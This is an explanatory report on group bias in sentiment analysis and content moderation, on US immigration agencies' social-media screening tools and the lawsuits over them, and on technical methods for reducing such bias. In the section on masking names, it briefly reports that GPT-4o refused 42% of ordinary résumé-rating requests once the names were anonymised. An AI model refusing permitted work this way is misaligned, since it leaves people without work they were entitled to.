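The audits leave little doubt that toxicity scores differed by group, but they cannot show whose posts were removed because of a score. Hartmann and colleagues cite interviews and surveys in which members of minorities say they are moderated more than other users, and disabled people describe censoring themselves or leaving after a platform wrongly removed their posts. These accounts show a real loss, but the users do not know whether a score was involved or what it was.

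### The end of Perspective and the turn to language models

Perspective API closes at the end of December 2026. Jigsaw attributes the closure to progress in AI and falling demand for a separate toxicity tool. It stopped considering requests from new users in February and offers no direct help with moving to another service.

This may not be good news for the groups that Perspective misjudged. Outside researchers had spent years documenting its weaknesses, whereas a site that replaces it with a general language model and its own written instructions has, in effect, a new and untested moderation tool. Two sites using the same model can get different errors if one tells it to flag "hate speech" and the other tells it to flag "anything that might upset our readers".

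Tests suggest that newer models have not solved the underlying problem. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five openly available systems in eleven languages. The systems ranged from a list of keywords to two current "guard models", which are language models trained to screen text for harm. The test consisted of hateful sentences and harmless ones that looked similar. In one English pair, the hateful sentence uses "queer" as an insult and the harmless one says "We fought hard for queer rights."

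The researchers measured the probability that a system gives a hateful sentence $h$ a higher score $S$ than a harmless one $n$:

$$\text{AUC}=P\big(S(h)>S(n)\big)$$

A system that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. The measure doesn't depend on a threshold, so it shows whether a system can tell the two kinds of sentence apart at all. The researchers compared these scores with how accurately individual native speakers classified the same sentences.

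The systems did worse than the native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Roman letters. The gap between the best- and worst-served languages therefore grew while average performance steadily improved, and a company that looked only at the average would have missed it.

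Two of the three researchers work for a company, Tuteliq. The researchers argue that software should identify what a message does, such as asking a child to keep a secret, because such acts are more alike across languages than the words are. Their results show that existing systems often fail, though their proposed remedy remains untested. They did not test the largest commercial models, but the recent model Hy4 also judged hate speech differently depending on its target, so the difficulty isn't limited to small languages.

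### Advertising filters

An advertising filter can reduce a news site's income even if every reader can see the article. Software sells most online advertising space through auctions that take place while a page loads. Many advertisers pay a "brand safety" company to check the page first, because they don't want their advertisements next to a report of a plane crash or a pornographic story. If the page fails the check, the advertiser doesn't bid or the filter blocks the advertisement. The publisher then earns less from the article and usually can't see which rule the page failed.

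The oldest method is a list of forbidden words. In 2019, Vice Media, a news and entertainment company, announced that it would no longer let advertisers block 25 words on its sites, including "gay" and "Muslim". That year CHEQ, a company that checks online advertising, examined articles in two LGBTQ publications, *The Advocate* and *PinkNews*, and reported that typical keyword lists would block ads on 73% of their neutral or positive stories. In 2020, Vice found that its coverage of the police killing of George Floyd, the protests that followed and racial inequality earned 57% less per ad shown than its other news.

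These are large effects, but both companies stood to gain from reporting them. CHEQ sold an alternative to keyword lists, and Vice wanted advertisers to stop using them. Vice also compared different subjects. Advertisers tend to avoid reports of violence whoever the victim is, so some of the 57% may have nothing to do with race. And because Vice was a general publisher, its figure does not measure the losses of a Black-owned newspaper that covers racism every day, though it suggests they would be larger.

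Companies that sell the filters generally reply that each advertiser chooses which words to block, and that newer products judge the whole page. The first point is partly fair, since nobody forces an advertiser to block "lesbian", but an advertiser who accepts a ready-made list of thousands of words has probably never considered that one.

Companies use sentiment analysis to judge the whole page. Integral Ad Science, one of the largest in the business, offers to classify pages by sentiment and emotion. This could help a cheerful article about a lesbian wedding that a keyword list would block. It would not help an accurate report of an attack on a gay couple, because the report describes a bad event in negative words.

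Such a filter can disadvantage an outlet even if the software has no bias and applies the same rules to every publisher. In an invented example, a filter blocks 80% of articles about violence or discrimination and 10% of all others. At a general news site, where such stories make up 10% of the output, it blocks 17% of articles. At a site for a group that faces a lot of discrimination, where they make up 40%, it blocks 38%. An advertiser could avoid this by exempting news organisations it trusts.

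The Vice and CHEQ figures show how a publisher can lose income by reporting what its readers need to know. They concern words and subjects, though, so they don't establish whether sentiment scores themselves have cost Black or LGBTQ outlets money.

### The cost of missed abuse

The simplest way to reduce false positives is to flag fewer posts, but this may harm the same groups in another way, because much of the abuse that gets through is aimed at them. The 2025 audit measured both false positives and missed abuse. The table compares long comments, in which the hatred is mostly explicit, with a partly machine-written collection of implicit hatred, which contains few slurs. An example of implicit hatred is a sentence that ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin.

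| Service | Explicit: harmless texts flagged | Explicit: hateful texts missed | Implicit: harmless texts flagged | Implicit: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

Perspective missed three quarters of the implicitly hateful texts. Its false positive rate alone doesn't show this problem, because it flagged only about one harmless text in 80. The words that led services to pass hateful texts as harmless included "lucky", "health" and "brave".

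Half of the texts in these tests were hateful. The share on a real site is much smaller, so wrongly flagged posts can outnumber correctly flagged ones. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the type of abuse. If 300 of a site's 10,000 posts were abusive and the services made errors at the rates they showed on explicit hatred, Amazon's would wrongly flag about 728 harmless posts and miss 24 abusive ones. Perspective would wrongly flag about 320 and miss 63.

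Switching from Amazon's service to Perspective would therefore spare about 407 harmless posts and let through about 38 more abusive ones, a ratio of roughly 11 to 1. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the site does with flagged posts. Eleven needless checks by a moderator may be worthwhile to catch one threat, but 11 mistakes do much more harm if the site suspends people automatically. Real posts are also harder to judge than the ones tested, because the researchers kept only comments on which all the human raters agreed.

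The balance also differs between groups. In the audit, terms for Latino people often lowered the scores, which should protect harmless posts about them but also makes hateful ones easier to miss. The audit did find that services missed a lot of hatred aimed at Latino, Asian and disabled people. LGBTQ people faced both kinds of error. The word "gay" raised the scores of harmless sentences, and hateful sentences that avoided such words often passed.

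Members of these groups do not necessarily want a more lenient filter. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that LGBTQ people and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment from Reddit, Twitter or 4chan toxic. A drag queen may reasonably want a site to leave her jokes alone and remove the insults that strangers send her. If the software scores the jokes as more toxic than the insults, no single threshold can do both, and the site would need software that ranks the posts more accurately.

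A threshold forces a choice between flagging more harmless text and missing more harm, but poor software can do both. Sabadin and colleagues found that one system made both errors most often in the same language. They also point out that reporting false positives alone is misleading. A system that cannot process a language and flags nothing in it has a false positive rate of zero, so it appears to treat that language's speakers most fairly.

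Moderation errors can have far worse consequences than the removal of a post. As Sabadin and colleagues recount, an assessment commissioned by Facebook concluded that the company had not done enough before 2018 to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. Amnesty International reported that during the war in northern Ethiopia, Meta's moderation systems failed to detect and respond properly to posts targeting Tigrayans, while its recommendation algorithms spread such posts further.

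## Government screening of travellers, visa holders and critics

When a government agency misreads a post, the person who wrote it may lose a visa or be investigated. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, where two agencies in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) have bought software that searches social media. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) checks travellers, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) investigates visa holders and deports people. Journalists and civil liberties groups obtained many of the underlying documents through freedom of information requests.

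### Three search tools

Fivecast ONYX has the clearest link to sentiment analysis. According to 404 Media's *The A.I. Surveillance Tool DHS Uses to Detect ‘Sentiment and Emotion’*, CBP spent about $3.4 million on Fivecast's software between August 2019 and September 2022. An analyst can start from a phrase, an account or a few biographical details, or upload data in bulk. Fivecast demonstrates the process on the Boogaloo movement, a far-right American paramilitary group:

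1. The analyst enters phrases that the movement uses, such as "civil war 2".
2. The software finds accounts, and the analyst selects one.
3. The software collects everything available from that account and maps its connections to other people.

The product also searches for "risk terms and phrases" in several languages and charts anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise over time. One chart in the company's document shows a person's anger and disgust peaking in early 2020.

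Such a chart shows when someone's posts sound angry, but not what the person is angry about. A traveller with family in a war zone will probably sound angry and afraid whenever the news from home is bad. An analyst who sees only the peaks could mistake them for growing hostility towards the United States.

CBP told 404 Media that it analyses public information about travellers who it believes may threaten public safety, national security, or lawful trade and travel. The possible consequences of an ONYX search are less clear. In April 2025, the agency said without elaborating that ONYX is not used "for vetting or travel application processing", according to 404 Media's *The AI Tools CBP Is Using to Scan Social Media*. But CBP's May 2023 statement of work lists better "vetting capabilities" among the product's benefits. The agency may have changed its practice, or it may use "vetting" more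 narrowly in one statement than in the other.

CBP's other tool, Babel X, searches using a person's name, email address or telephone number. Motherboard's *Homeland Security Uses AI Tool to Analyze Social Media of U.S. Citizens* describes an internal CBP document that says the results include social media posts, employment history, internet addresses and the advertising identifiers of the person's phone. CBP uses them to look for "potential derogatory and confirmatory information" about travellers, persons of interest and people seeking benefits. These people can include US citizens and refugees. The agency keeps the results for 75 years, so a misread joke could stay on file for the rest of its author's life.

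The evidence that Babel X scores sentiment comes from its maker, Babel Street, which advertised the feature on its website. Motherboard does not attribute this claim to the CBP document. CBP therefore had a product that could apparently score sentiment, but nobody has shown that the agency's analysts used the scores.

ICE's tool, Giant Oak Search Technology (GOST), has an even weaker link to sentiment analysis. DHS's *Privacy Threshold Analysis* (2023), a form approved in 2019 and made public later, explains how ICE used it. Investigators uploaded 30 to 50 pieces of information about people of interest, including contact details and what they were studying. GOST then searched the open web, stored pages and commercial databases. It returned five kinds of result, none of which was sentiment: web pages with short summaries, links to the person's accounts, photographs, a map of family and associates,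 and locations.

GOST also ranked results from 0 to 100 for relevance to the analyst's mission, and analysts could give images a thumbs up or down, according to 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Database for Finding ‘Derogatory’ Online Speech*. ICE used what it found to locate people who had overstayed their visas and look for evidence of crime or threats to national security. It also set alerts for some visa applicants that went off when new material crossed a threshold. In a related programme, an automated check of government databases marked applicants red or green. An ICE officer reviewed the result before a consular officer made the final decision. ICE's contract for GOST ended in August 2022.

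In security screening, "derogatory" information is anything that counts against a person, such as a criminal record, so the word in these documents does not necessarily refer to insults. Software can search for such information without scoring tone. 404 Media reports that ICE used GOST to help decide whether posts were derogatory to the United States, but an analyst could make that judgement by reading them.

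### ICE's count of negative posts

ICE explicitly asked for sentiment analysis in a 2025 request to contractors. It wanted a company to monitor social media in real time and rate what it found as positive, neutral or negative, with results by time of day, week or month. The contractor's reports were to include the total number of "negative references to ICE" and separate totals for threats against leaders, employees and facilities.

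The Intercept found that ICE's request was nearly identical to one from 2020, which led to a $5.5 million contract with the defence contractor Barbaricum. The list of sites to watch still included Vine, a video service that had closed years before.

ICE justified the request by citing a rise in threats, which it said had spread from the internet to physical attacks on its buildings and employees' homes. Sentiment is a poor way to find threats, though an agency has good reason to look for them. Sentiment analysis would give a negative score to an ordinary complaint such as "ICE was horrible to my neighbour". It could also miss "I know where your children go to school", which may be a serious threat but contains no negative word. Software that measured only tone might even count a post thanking ICE for arresting "a horrible man" as a negative reference.

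The request ties the personal files to threats, so a negative rating alone would not have put someone's name in a file. Once the contractor identified a threat, it had to look for the author's legal name, address, Social Security number, employer, vehicle registration and criminal record. But the request also covers people whose language has "reached a level of concern", and it treats empathy with a group that has "violent tendencies" as a warning sign. Who is flagged therefore depends largely on how the contractor interprets these phrases.

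The request also bars the contractor from entering restricted sites or interacting with the people it watches. These limits seem at odds with the requests for the content of deleted messages and for the websites people visited before making a threat. The list of tasks includes no accuracy standard for the sentiment ratings, and the contractor writes its own quality control plan.

### What ICE bought, and the subpoenas

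The contract went to Amivero, a company in Virginia. *Amivero scores a pair of DHS wins*, in the trade publication OrangeSlices AI, lists an award of up to $8,186,088.51 for "Internet-Based Threat Risk Mitigation and Proactive Monitoring Services". *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (YAC News, 2026) reports that Amivero won the order on September 22, 2025, and that ICE has committed $3.4 million so far.

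YAC News, a little-known outlet, also describes a later version of the request, from May 2025. This version lists nine platforms, keeps the three sentiment ratings, and calls for the contractor to track a user's emotions, topics and posting frequency over days, weeks or months. *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises the investigation by the Christian Science Monitor and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, that brought the plan to wider attention in December.

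ICE asked for sentiment ratings and then bought a service with almost the same title as the request, so the ratings were probably part of the purchase. But an award notice cannot show whether Amivero delivers them or how ICE uses them. YAC News reports that ICE's privacy assessment describes searches built on "threat-based keywords". Software can find posts by keyword and then rate their sentiment, but a keyword search is not itself sentiment analysis. Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* (2025) reports that ICE separately bought monitoring software from Zignal Labs for $5.7 million, but that purchase does not establish that ICE uses sentiment analysis either.

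*ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit* (Krištopaitytė, 2026), published on December 2, 2026, most likely refers to *Bluesky Poster 1 v. Pirro*, a class action that four anonymous users of Bluesky, Instagram and X filed on November 16 and that became public on November 27. According to *Feds trying to unmask ICE critics with grand jury* (Robinson, 2026), the users' central allegation is that federal prosecutors issued at least 35 grand jury subpoenas to social media companies to learn who was criticising ICE under a pseudonym. The users argue that the investigation is a bad-faith attempt to gather intelligence and retaliate against protected political speech, and they want the court to stop it.

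The ACLU's *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026) presents the case as a challenge to subpoenas that threaten the users' anonymity, not to software that scores posts. To connect that threat to sentiment analysis, the users would have to show that a negative rating first drew investigators' attention to their posts.

### *United Auto Workers v. Department of State*

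Three labour unions brought a broader case against the State Department and DHS in autumn 2025, represented by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and other lawyers. EFF's *United Auto Workers v. U.S. Department of State* (2025) sets out their main claim, that the government uses "AI and other automated technologies" to watch the accounts of visa holders and permanent residents so it can identify and punish those who express views it dislikes. The unions argue that this violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions.

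This describes a search for opinions and is not an allegation of sentiment scoring. Software could find opinions by matching keywords, detecting stance or querying a language model, and a sentiment score would be a crude substitute for any of these.

In their amended complaint of May 2026, which EFF (2026) published, the unions describe noncitizens who delete their accounts, erase old posts and avoid protests that might be photographed. They also describe some US citizens who keep quiet to protect relatives and friends. People react this way because they believe an agency is watching, so the harm the unions allege could occur even if the software were perfectly accurate or the programme used no sentiment software.

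On October 1, 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein denied the government's motion to dismiss, allowing the case to proceed (EFF, 2026). Femia (2026), in *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration's Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*, calls this the unions' first major victory in the case. At this stage, a judge generally assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, so the unions still have to prove what the government does and which tools it uses.

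### The government's answer

DHS calls the accusation that it suppresses speech "categorically FALSE" and says ICE investigates credible threats to its staff. YAC News reports that the department cites an 8,000% increase in death threats since Donald Trump returned to office but would not give the annual count behind it. An increase of that size could mean a rise from 1 threat to 81 or from 100 to 8,100. Lauren Regan, a lawyer for several people investigated over their posts, said her cases involved rude remarks and "nothing that comes close to true threats."

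The government's main reassurance about accuracy is that people make the decisions. *Open Source and Social Media Analysis* (2025), an entry in DHS's public inventory of its AI systems, describes a CBP tool. According to the entry, an officer or analyst reviews the tool's output, which is "not used as the sole basis for action or decision making". The listed vendor is NexisXplore, so this assurance does not directly cover ONYX or Babel X. The entry lists translation, text detection and image recognition among the tool's functions, but not sentiment scoring.

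Human review will catch some mistakes, though reviewers tend to follow a recommendation, as Wilson and colleagues found with résumés. A flag can also affect a decision without being its sole basis. Suppose software flags 200 of 10,000 harmless travellers from one group and 400 of 10,000 from another. If officers question everyone flagged and find a separate reason to refuse 5% of them, they refuse 10 people from the first group and 20 from the second. Each refusal has its own justification, but the second group has twice as many because officers questioned twice as many of its members after the software flagged them.

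The inventory entry gives January 1, 2025 as the date the tool went into operation, but it lists pre-deployment testing as "in-progress". The impact assessment, independent review and staff training are also unfinished. According to the entry, the training data cover many kinds of language "so as not to cause bias toward a specific demographic". An error rate for each language would show whether the developers achieved this aim.

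### How screening could disadvantage a group

The most obvious risk is that software will misread some languages. Babel Street advertises access to material in more than 200 languages, and software is unlikely to interpret them all equally accurately. Sabadin and colleagues found that moderation systems performed close to chance in Arabic, and the tests of sentiment tools in other languages found biases that English tests would miss. Translating posts into English first does not avoid the problem, because the translation may lose a joke or turn an idiom into a literal threat, and the next program then scores the mistranslated text.

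Religious and political vocabulary can cause errors even when the translation is correct. Many Arabic speakers call a relative who died in a war a *shahid*, or martyr. "Jihad" means struggle and is also an ordinary first name. Software trained on text where these words appear mostly in reports about terrorism may treat a condolence message or a person's name as a warning sign.

An agency's choice of whom to screen can also create unequal outcomes. ICE used GOST to monitor student, exchange and visitor visa applicants from selected consular posts, and an earlier pilot concentrated on posts in "countries of concern". Suppose the software wrongly flags 2% of harmless applicants of every nationality, and two countries each have 10,000 harmless applicants. If the agency screens all the applicants from the first country and 500 from the second, it wrongly flags 200 people from the first and 10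 from the second. An audit of the software would find no bias. Immigration rules often treat nationalities differently, so the selection may be lawful, but it still causes more people from the first country to be wrongly flagged.

In the same pilot, officials worked with Giant Oak on the system's ability to "filter various Arabic naming conventions". Julie Mao of Just Futures Law, an immigrant rights group, told 404 Media that the records raise concern about discriminatory targeting of Arab communities. Another, more innocent explanation is that English speakers spell the same Arabic name in many ways, and better matching would reduce the risk of confusing one person with another. That would help the people ICE was already screening, but it would not make the choice of countries any fairer.

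GOST could have reinforced that choice. When an analyst selected a result as valuable, the selection influenced how the system ranked results in later searches. If analysts spent most of their time on people from a few countries, the system learned what was relevant mostly from those cases. It is unknown whether this made its rankings less fair.

### Viewpoint and group

Punishing people for their opinions and treating groups unequally are overlapping problems, but they have different causes, and better software affects them in opposite ways. Critics often treat them as one problem.

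Suppose a program recognises criticism of ICE without error and an agency investigates 1% of the critics. If 700 in every 1,000 people from immigrant families who post about ICE are critical, compared with 400 in every 1,000 other people who do, the agency investigates 7 people per 1,000 in the first group and 4 in the second. The agency discriminates by viewpoint, and immigrant families bear more of the burden because a larger share of them hold that view.

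Now suppose two people make the same criticism, one in Spanish and one in English, and the program is twice as likely to classify the Spanish version as a threat. This is discrimination by group, since the opinion is identical. More accurate software would reduce this discrimination, whereas in the first example it would only help the agency find more of its critics.

The unions' case and the ICE subpoena case are mainly about viewpoint, as is the programme DHS announced in April 2025 to screen noncitizens' social media for antisemitism. At the time, the government was revoking the visas of students who had protested against Israel. 404 Media does not report which software, if any, carries out the screening. Software that misclassified criticism of Israel as hatred of Jews would probably affect Arab and Muslim applicants most, because of both their views and the words they use.

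People have lost visas after officials looked at social media. The ACLU of Minnesota describes a student, Ismail, whom officials questioned for hours about his politics, his religion and his friends' posts. They cancelled his visa and deported him, though the government later let him study in the United States. The ACLU's account does not mention a sentiment score.

Neither the reporting on ONYX, Babel X and GOST nor the CBP inventory entry gives an error rate by language or nationality. According to *Social Media Monitoring*, by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, department officials regularly describe these programmes to Congress but rarely discuss whether they work or what risks they carry.

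DHS could run a basic test of its screening tools without investigating anyone. It could ask native speakers to write several hundred harmless posts about travel, religion, politics and bereavement in each of the main languages it screens. It could then mix these posts with realistic threats and publish how often each tool flags the harmless posts and misses the threats. To test for nationality bias, it could attach the same posts to invented applicants from different countries.

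## Technical attempts to remove the bias

When scores differ by group in a test, a developer can change the software's input text, the examples it learns from, its parameters or its training objective. With a language model, the simplest option is to add an instruction to ignore identity. Most of these remedies narrow the gap for the groups they target, but they often have drawbacks that the usual accuracy figures do not capture.

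### Hiding the identity terms

Masking is the simplest remedy. Before scoring a text, the program deletes words such as "gay" and "straight" or replaces them with a neutral marker. "I am gay" and "I am straight" then become the same sentence and get the same score.

Google may have done something like this after it apologised for the scores that Motherboard reported in 2017. In *Potential Pitfalls With Automatic Sentiment Analysis*, Ungless, Ross and Belle (2023) tested the sentiment tools of Google, Amazon and IBM and three lexicon tools, VADER, AFINN and LIWC. They made 29,472 test sentences by putting combinations of 30 identity terms into Kiritchenko and Mohammad's templates. Some of the average scores are below, on a scale from −1 to +1. They are negative because most of the emotion words in the test are negative.

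| Person in the sentence | Google | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| man | −0.225 | −0.340 |
| straight man | −0.225 | −0.354 |
| gay man | −0.225 | −0.540 |
| heterosexual man | −0.225 | −0.624 |
| demisexual man | −0.240 | −0.349 |
| same gender loving man | −0.086 | −0.357 |

Google's tool gave the same average score to "man" alone and to "man" with any of ten common terms for sexuality, which strongly suggests that the software ignored those terms. Amazon's tool showed the same pattern with a slightly different set of terms. For instance, "asexual" changed Amazon's scores but not Google's. IBM's tool showed no sign of ignoring such terms.

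The apparent correction covered only the words that someone had thought to include. "Same gender loving", a term some Black people use for themselves, raised Google's score, probably because it contains "loving". Google's tool scored sentences about queer women lower than sentences about queer men (−0.25 against −0.20), and Amazon's tool had a similar gap. Overall, though, Google's tool scored queer identities slightly higher than others, so the remaining errors do not all lower the scores of queer identities.

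Masking can also remove information that the software needs. In some Black and Latino queer communities, "sickening" is high praise, and an identity term elsewhere in the sentence may be the only clue to that meaning. Ungless has since argued that simple fixes of this kind often do more harm than good. The sentiment study shows that the correction was incomplete, but it cannot show whether the correction did more harm than good in Google's or Amazon's tool, because it has no scores from before the correction and did not count misread slang.

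The loss of information is more serious in moderation. "We don't hire gay people" contains no insult or emotional word, and if a program skips "gay", the sentence becomes "We don't hire people". Replacing the word with a neutral marker is better than deleting it, because a classifier can learn that refusing to hire members of any group is hostile. But the marker hides the difference between "queer" as an insult and "queer" as a name that people choose for themselves.

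Masking fails when something else in the text reveals the group. Taking out the word "Black" leaves the grammar of African American English in place, and a man who writes about his husband has no identity term to mask. Masking would not have helped with LIWC either, the only one of the six tools that scored queer identities lower overall. LIWC measures the share of emotional words in a text, so a longer description of a person lowers the share of positive words. Replacing an identity term with a neutral marker would not fix this, because the marker also counts as a word.

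Employers can mask names with ready-made software. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five language models rate 60 Japanese résumés from 1 to 10 under 12 male and 12 female names. These were ratings of candidates, not sentiment scores. Women's names raised the rating by 0.16 points on average, and removing the names eliminated nearly all of that gap.

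This was bound to happen, because the male and female versions differed only in the name and became identical without it. Real résumés contain other clues. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite research in which hobbies and references to languages still led to bias after anonymisation. Unexpectedly, GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests when a marker for a private person replaced the name, so the researchers excluded it from this part of the analysis. The other models gave the two identical texts in a pair different ratings about 17% of the time, even with randomness set to its minimum.

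### Adding harmless examples

A developer can instead leave the identity terms in and correct what the software learns about them. In the best-known attempt, Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, the company behind Perspective, worked on a toxicity classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages (*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, 2017). The classifier gave high scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man".

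The researchers looked for the cause in the training data. "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test data, then more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. "Queer" and "homosexual" were also over-represented in toxic comments, by factors of five and four, and "lesbian" and "Muslim" by a factor of about two.

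Their remedy had three steps:

1. They listed 51 identity terms and found those with the most disproportionate share of toxic comments.
2. They took passages containing these terms from Wikipedia articles and assumed that the passages were harmless. A check of 1,000 confirmed this for 99.5%.
3. They added enough passages for each term to bring its share of toxic comments into line with the average, separately for short and long texts. Length mattered because toxic comments tend to be short. Long harmless passages alone might leave the classifier suspicious of short sentences such as "I am gay".

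This took only 4,620 passages, less than 4% of the original data. The researchers also trained a control version with 4,620 random passages to test whether any extra Wikipedia text would have the same effect.

To measure the bias, they put the terms into harmless templates, such as "I am a … person, ask me anything", and hostile ones, such as "I hate all …". They then compared each term's false positive rate, $FPR_t$, with the overall rate, and added up the differences:

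$$\sum_{t}\left|FPR-FPR_t\right|$$

A total of 0 would mean that harmless sentences were equally likely to be flagged whichever term they contained. The researchers calculated a total in the same way for toxic sentences that the classifier missed. The last two rows give the probability that the classifier scores a toxic text higher than a harmless one.

| Measure | Original | Random passages added | Balancing passages added |
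|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in false positives | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Differences in missed toxic sentences | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| Ranking of ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| Ranking of template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |

The differences in false positives fell by 29%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary comments. The control model did slightly worse than the original, so the improvement came from the choice of passages. The reported totals presumably cover all ten copies of each model that the researchers trained, because the total for a single model tested on 51 terms cannot exceed 51. If so, the average gap per term fell from about 15 percentage points to 10, a real improvement that still left most of the bias in place.

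The templates test the same terms that the researchers had balanced, in sentences much simpler than real comments. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) replaced them with a large set of real comments in which people had marked references to identity. Using measures that do not depend on a threshold, the researchers found further, subtler bias in publicly available models. In the larger audit by Hartmann and colleagues, LGBTQ terms still raised Perspective's scores.

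Balancing relies on correct labels. If raters have marked friendly tweets in African American English as offensive, adding a few thousand encyclopedia passages will not correct the classifier, because they are in standard English. The developer has to correct the labels, for instance by telling the raters which dialect they are reading. Balancing also works one word at a time, which suits "lesbian" better than "black" or "white", because these two words are mostly used in senses unrelated to race.

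### Altering the numbers inside the model

Another group of methods changes how the software represents words. In a set of word vectors, a developer can look for the direction $g$ that separates, say, typically white names from typically Black ones. If $g$ has length 1, the developer removes that direction from each word's vector $w$ like this:

$$w'=w-(w\cdot g)\,g$$

Suppose two names have the vectors (0.6, 0.5) and (−0.6, 0.5), and the first number encodes the racial difference. Removing that difference turns both vectors into (0, 0.5), so a classifier trained on the new vectors gives the two names the same score. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, and the racial association is rarely confined to one direction. Two names can become equal along $g$ and still have different neighbours, such as the names of districts or colleges.

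The loss of accuracy varies. Adjusting the vectors did not reduce accuracy in Speer's demonstration, but Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, cite a comparison in which altering vectors reduced performance much more than adding copies of the training texts with the gendered words swapped. The effect on bias in the finished product is also hard to predict, since Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no dependable link between bias in vectors and bias in the applications built on them.

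A newer version of the idea works on language models while they run. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) identified directions related to race and gender in the numbers a model computes as it reads a job application, and neutralised them. They found the directions with a simple artificial data set, but the correction also worked in realistic hiring tasks. It reduced the bias to below 2.5% in every test, and usually below 1%, while largely preserving the models' performance.

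Karvonen and Marks's method is the most promising for hiring, partly because it does not depend on finding every word that reveals an applicant's group. The models inferred group membership from clues such as the applicant's college, and the models' written reasoning showed no sign of it. But a company that rents a closed model such as GPT or Claude cannot edit its internal numbers, and someone has to find a direction in those numbers for each group. Karvonen and Marks did this only for race and gender, so their work does not address bias against deaf applicants.

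### Penalising differences during training

During training, a developer can add a penalty for scoring a text and its swapped copy differently. If $L$ is the ordinary error, $S(x)$ the score of a text and $S(x')$ the score of the copy, training minimises

$$L+\lambda\,\left|S(x)-S(x')\right|$$

averaged over the training texts. The developer chooses $\lambda$, which sets how much accuracy to give up for equal scores. HireVue's penalty for differences between demographic groups follows the same principle, but compares groups of people instead of pairs of texts.

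Huang and colleagues used such penalties on language models that write text. When they gave GPT-2 an opening about a friend who was a baker, it tended to write more cheerful continuations than when the friend was an accountant. To measure such differences, they generated 1,000 continuations for each opening, scored their sentiment from 0 to 1 and compared the two sets of scores:

$$W_1=\text{mean}_{\tau\in[0,1]}\big|P(S_a>\tau)-P(S_b>\tau)\big|$$

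$W_1$ is the difference between the shares of each group's texts that score above a threshold $\tau$, averaged over all possible thresholds. If every text about bakers scored 0.7 and every text about accountants 0.5, thresholds between those values would separate the groups completely and all others not at all, so $W_1$ would be 0.2. The actual figure for GPT-2 was 0.13. The measure suits a product whose future threshold is unknown, and unlike a difference between averages, it also captures differences in how spread out the groups' scores are.

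The researchers then trained two models of their own, one on news and one on Wikipedia articles, and tried two penalties during training. The first penalised differences between the model's internal numbers after "baker" and after "accountant", whatever those numbers represented. The second applied a small sentiment classifier to the numbers and penalised only differences in its output, so the model could keep what it had learned about the two jobs.

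Both penalties reduced the bias, and the second did less damage. To avoid relying on sentiment tools alone, the researchers had people rate 50 continuations per opening. With the second penalty, $W_1$ fell from 0.333 to 0.056 for designers and accountants, and from 0.291 to 0.155 for "Libya is" and "Iceland is".

A drawback of the correction was that the models wrote less about the subject. In the news model, 9.9% of continuations mentioned the occupation before the correction. With the second penalty, this fell to 6.4% at the weakest setting and 2.4% at the strongest. Continuations of prompts about bakers and accountants can therefore become equally positive because they mention neither occupation. The usual measure of quality, which reflects how well a model predicts text, hardly changed.

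Current training methods have a similar problem. Developers often train a language model to produce answers that score well with a reward model, a second program that imitates human ratings. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that this training made a small model's answers more helpful but also increased the differences between its answers to prompts that varied only in race or gender. The differences grew partly because the reward model gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man.

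Researchers tried four ways to counteract the bias. One penalised differences in the probability of each next word. The model did well on tests with fixed answers, but in free text it inserted irrelevant phrases about the person's group, and its answers for the two groups differed more as they got longer. The best method compared whole answers. It changed the gendered words in answers written for a man, then checked whether the reward model scored them as highly as answers written for a woman under the same prompt. Using the same prompt cancels any general preference the reward model has for prompts about men.

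All four methods kept most of the gain in helpfulness and slowed the growth of bias, but none prevented it. The model was least biased before this training, when it was also least helpful. Demir and colleagues applied the penalties only to questions where race or gender should not affect the answer. Someone has to judge this for each kind of question, since a medical answer may properly depend on the patient's sex.

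### Telling a language model to ignore identity

Instructing a model to ignore name and gender is free and possible with any model, including closed ones, but the evidence that it reduces bias is poor. Hoffstedde and colleagues told their five models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. The advantage for women's names fell from 0.16 to 0.14 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. Llama 3.3 showed a significant preference only with the instruction. The researchers tried only one wording, so a better one may exist.

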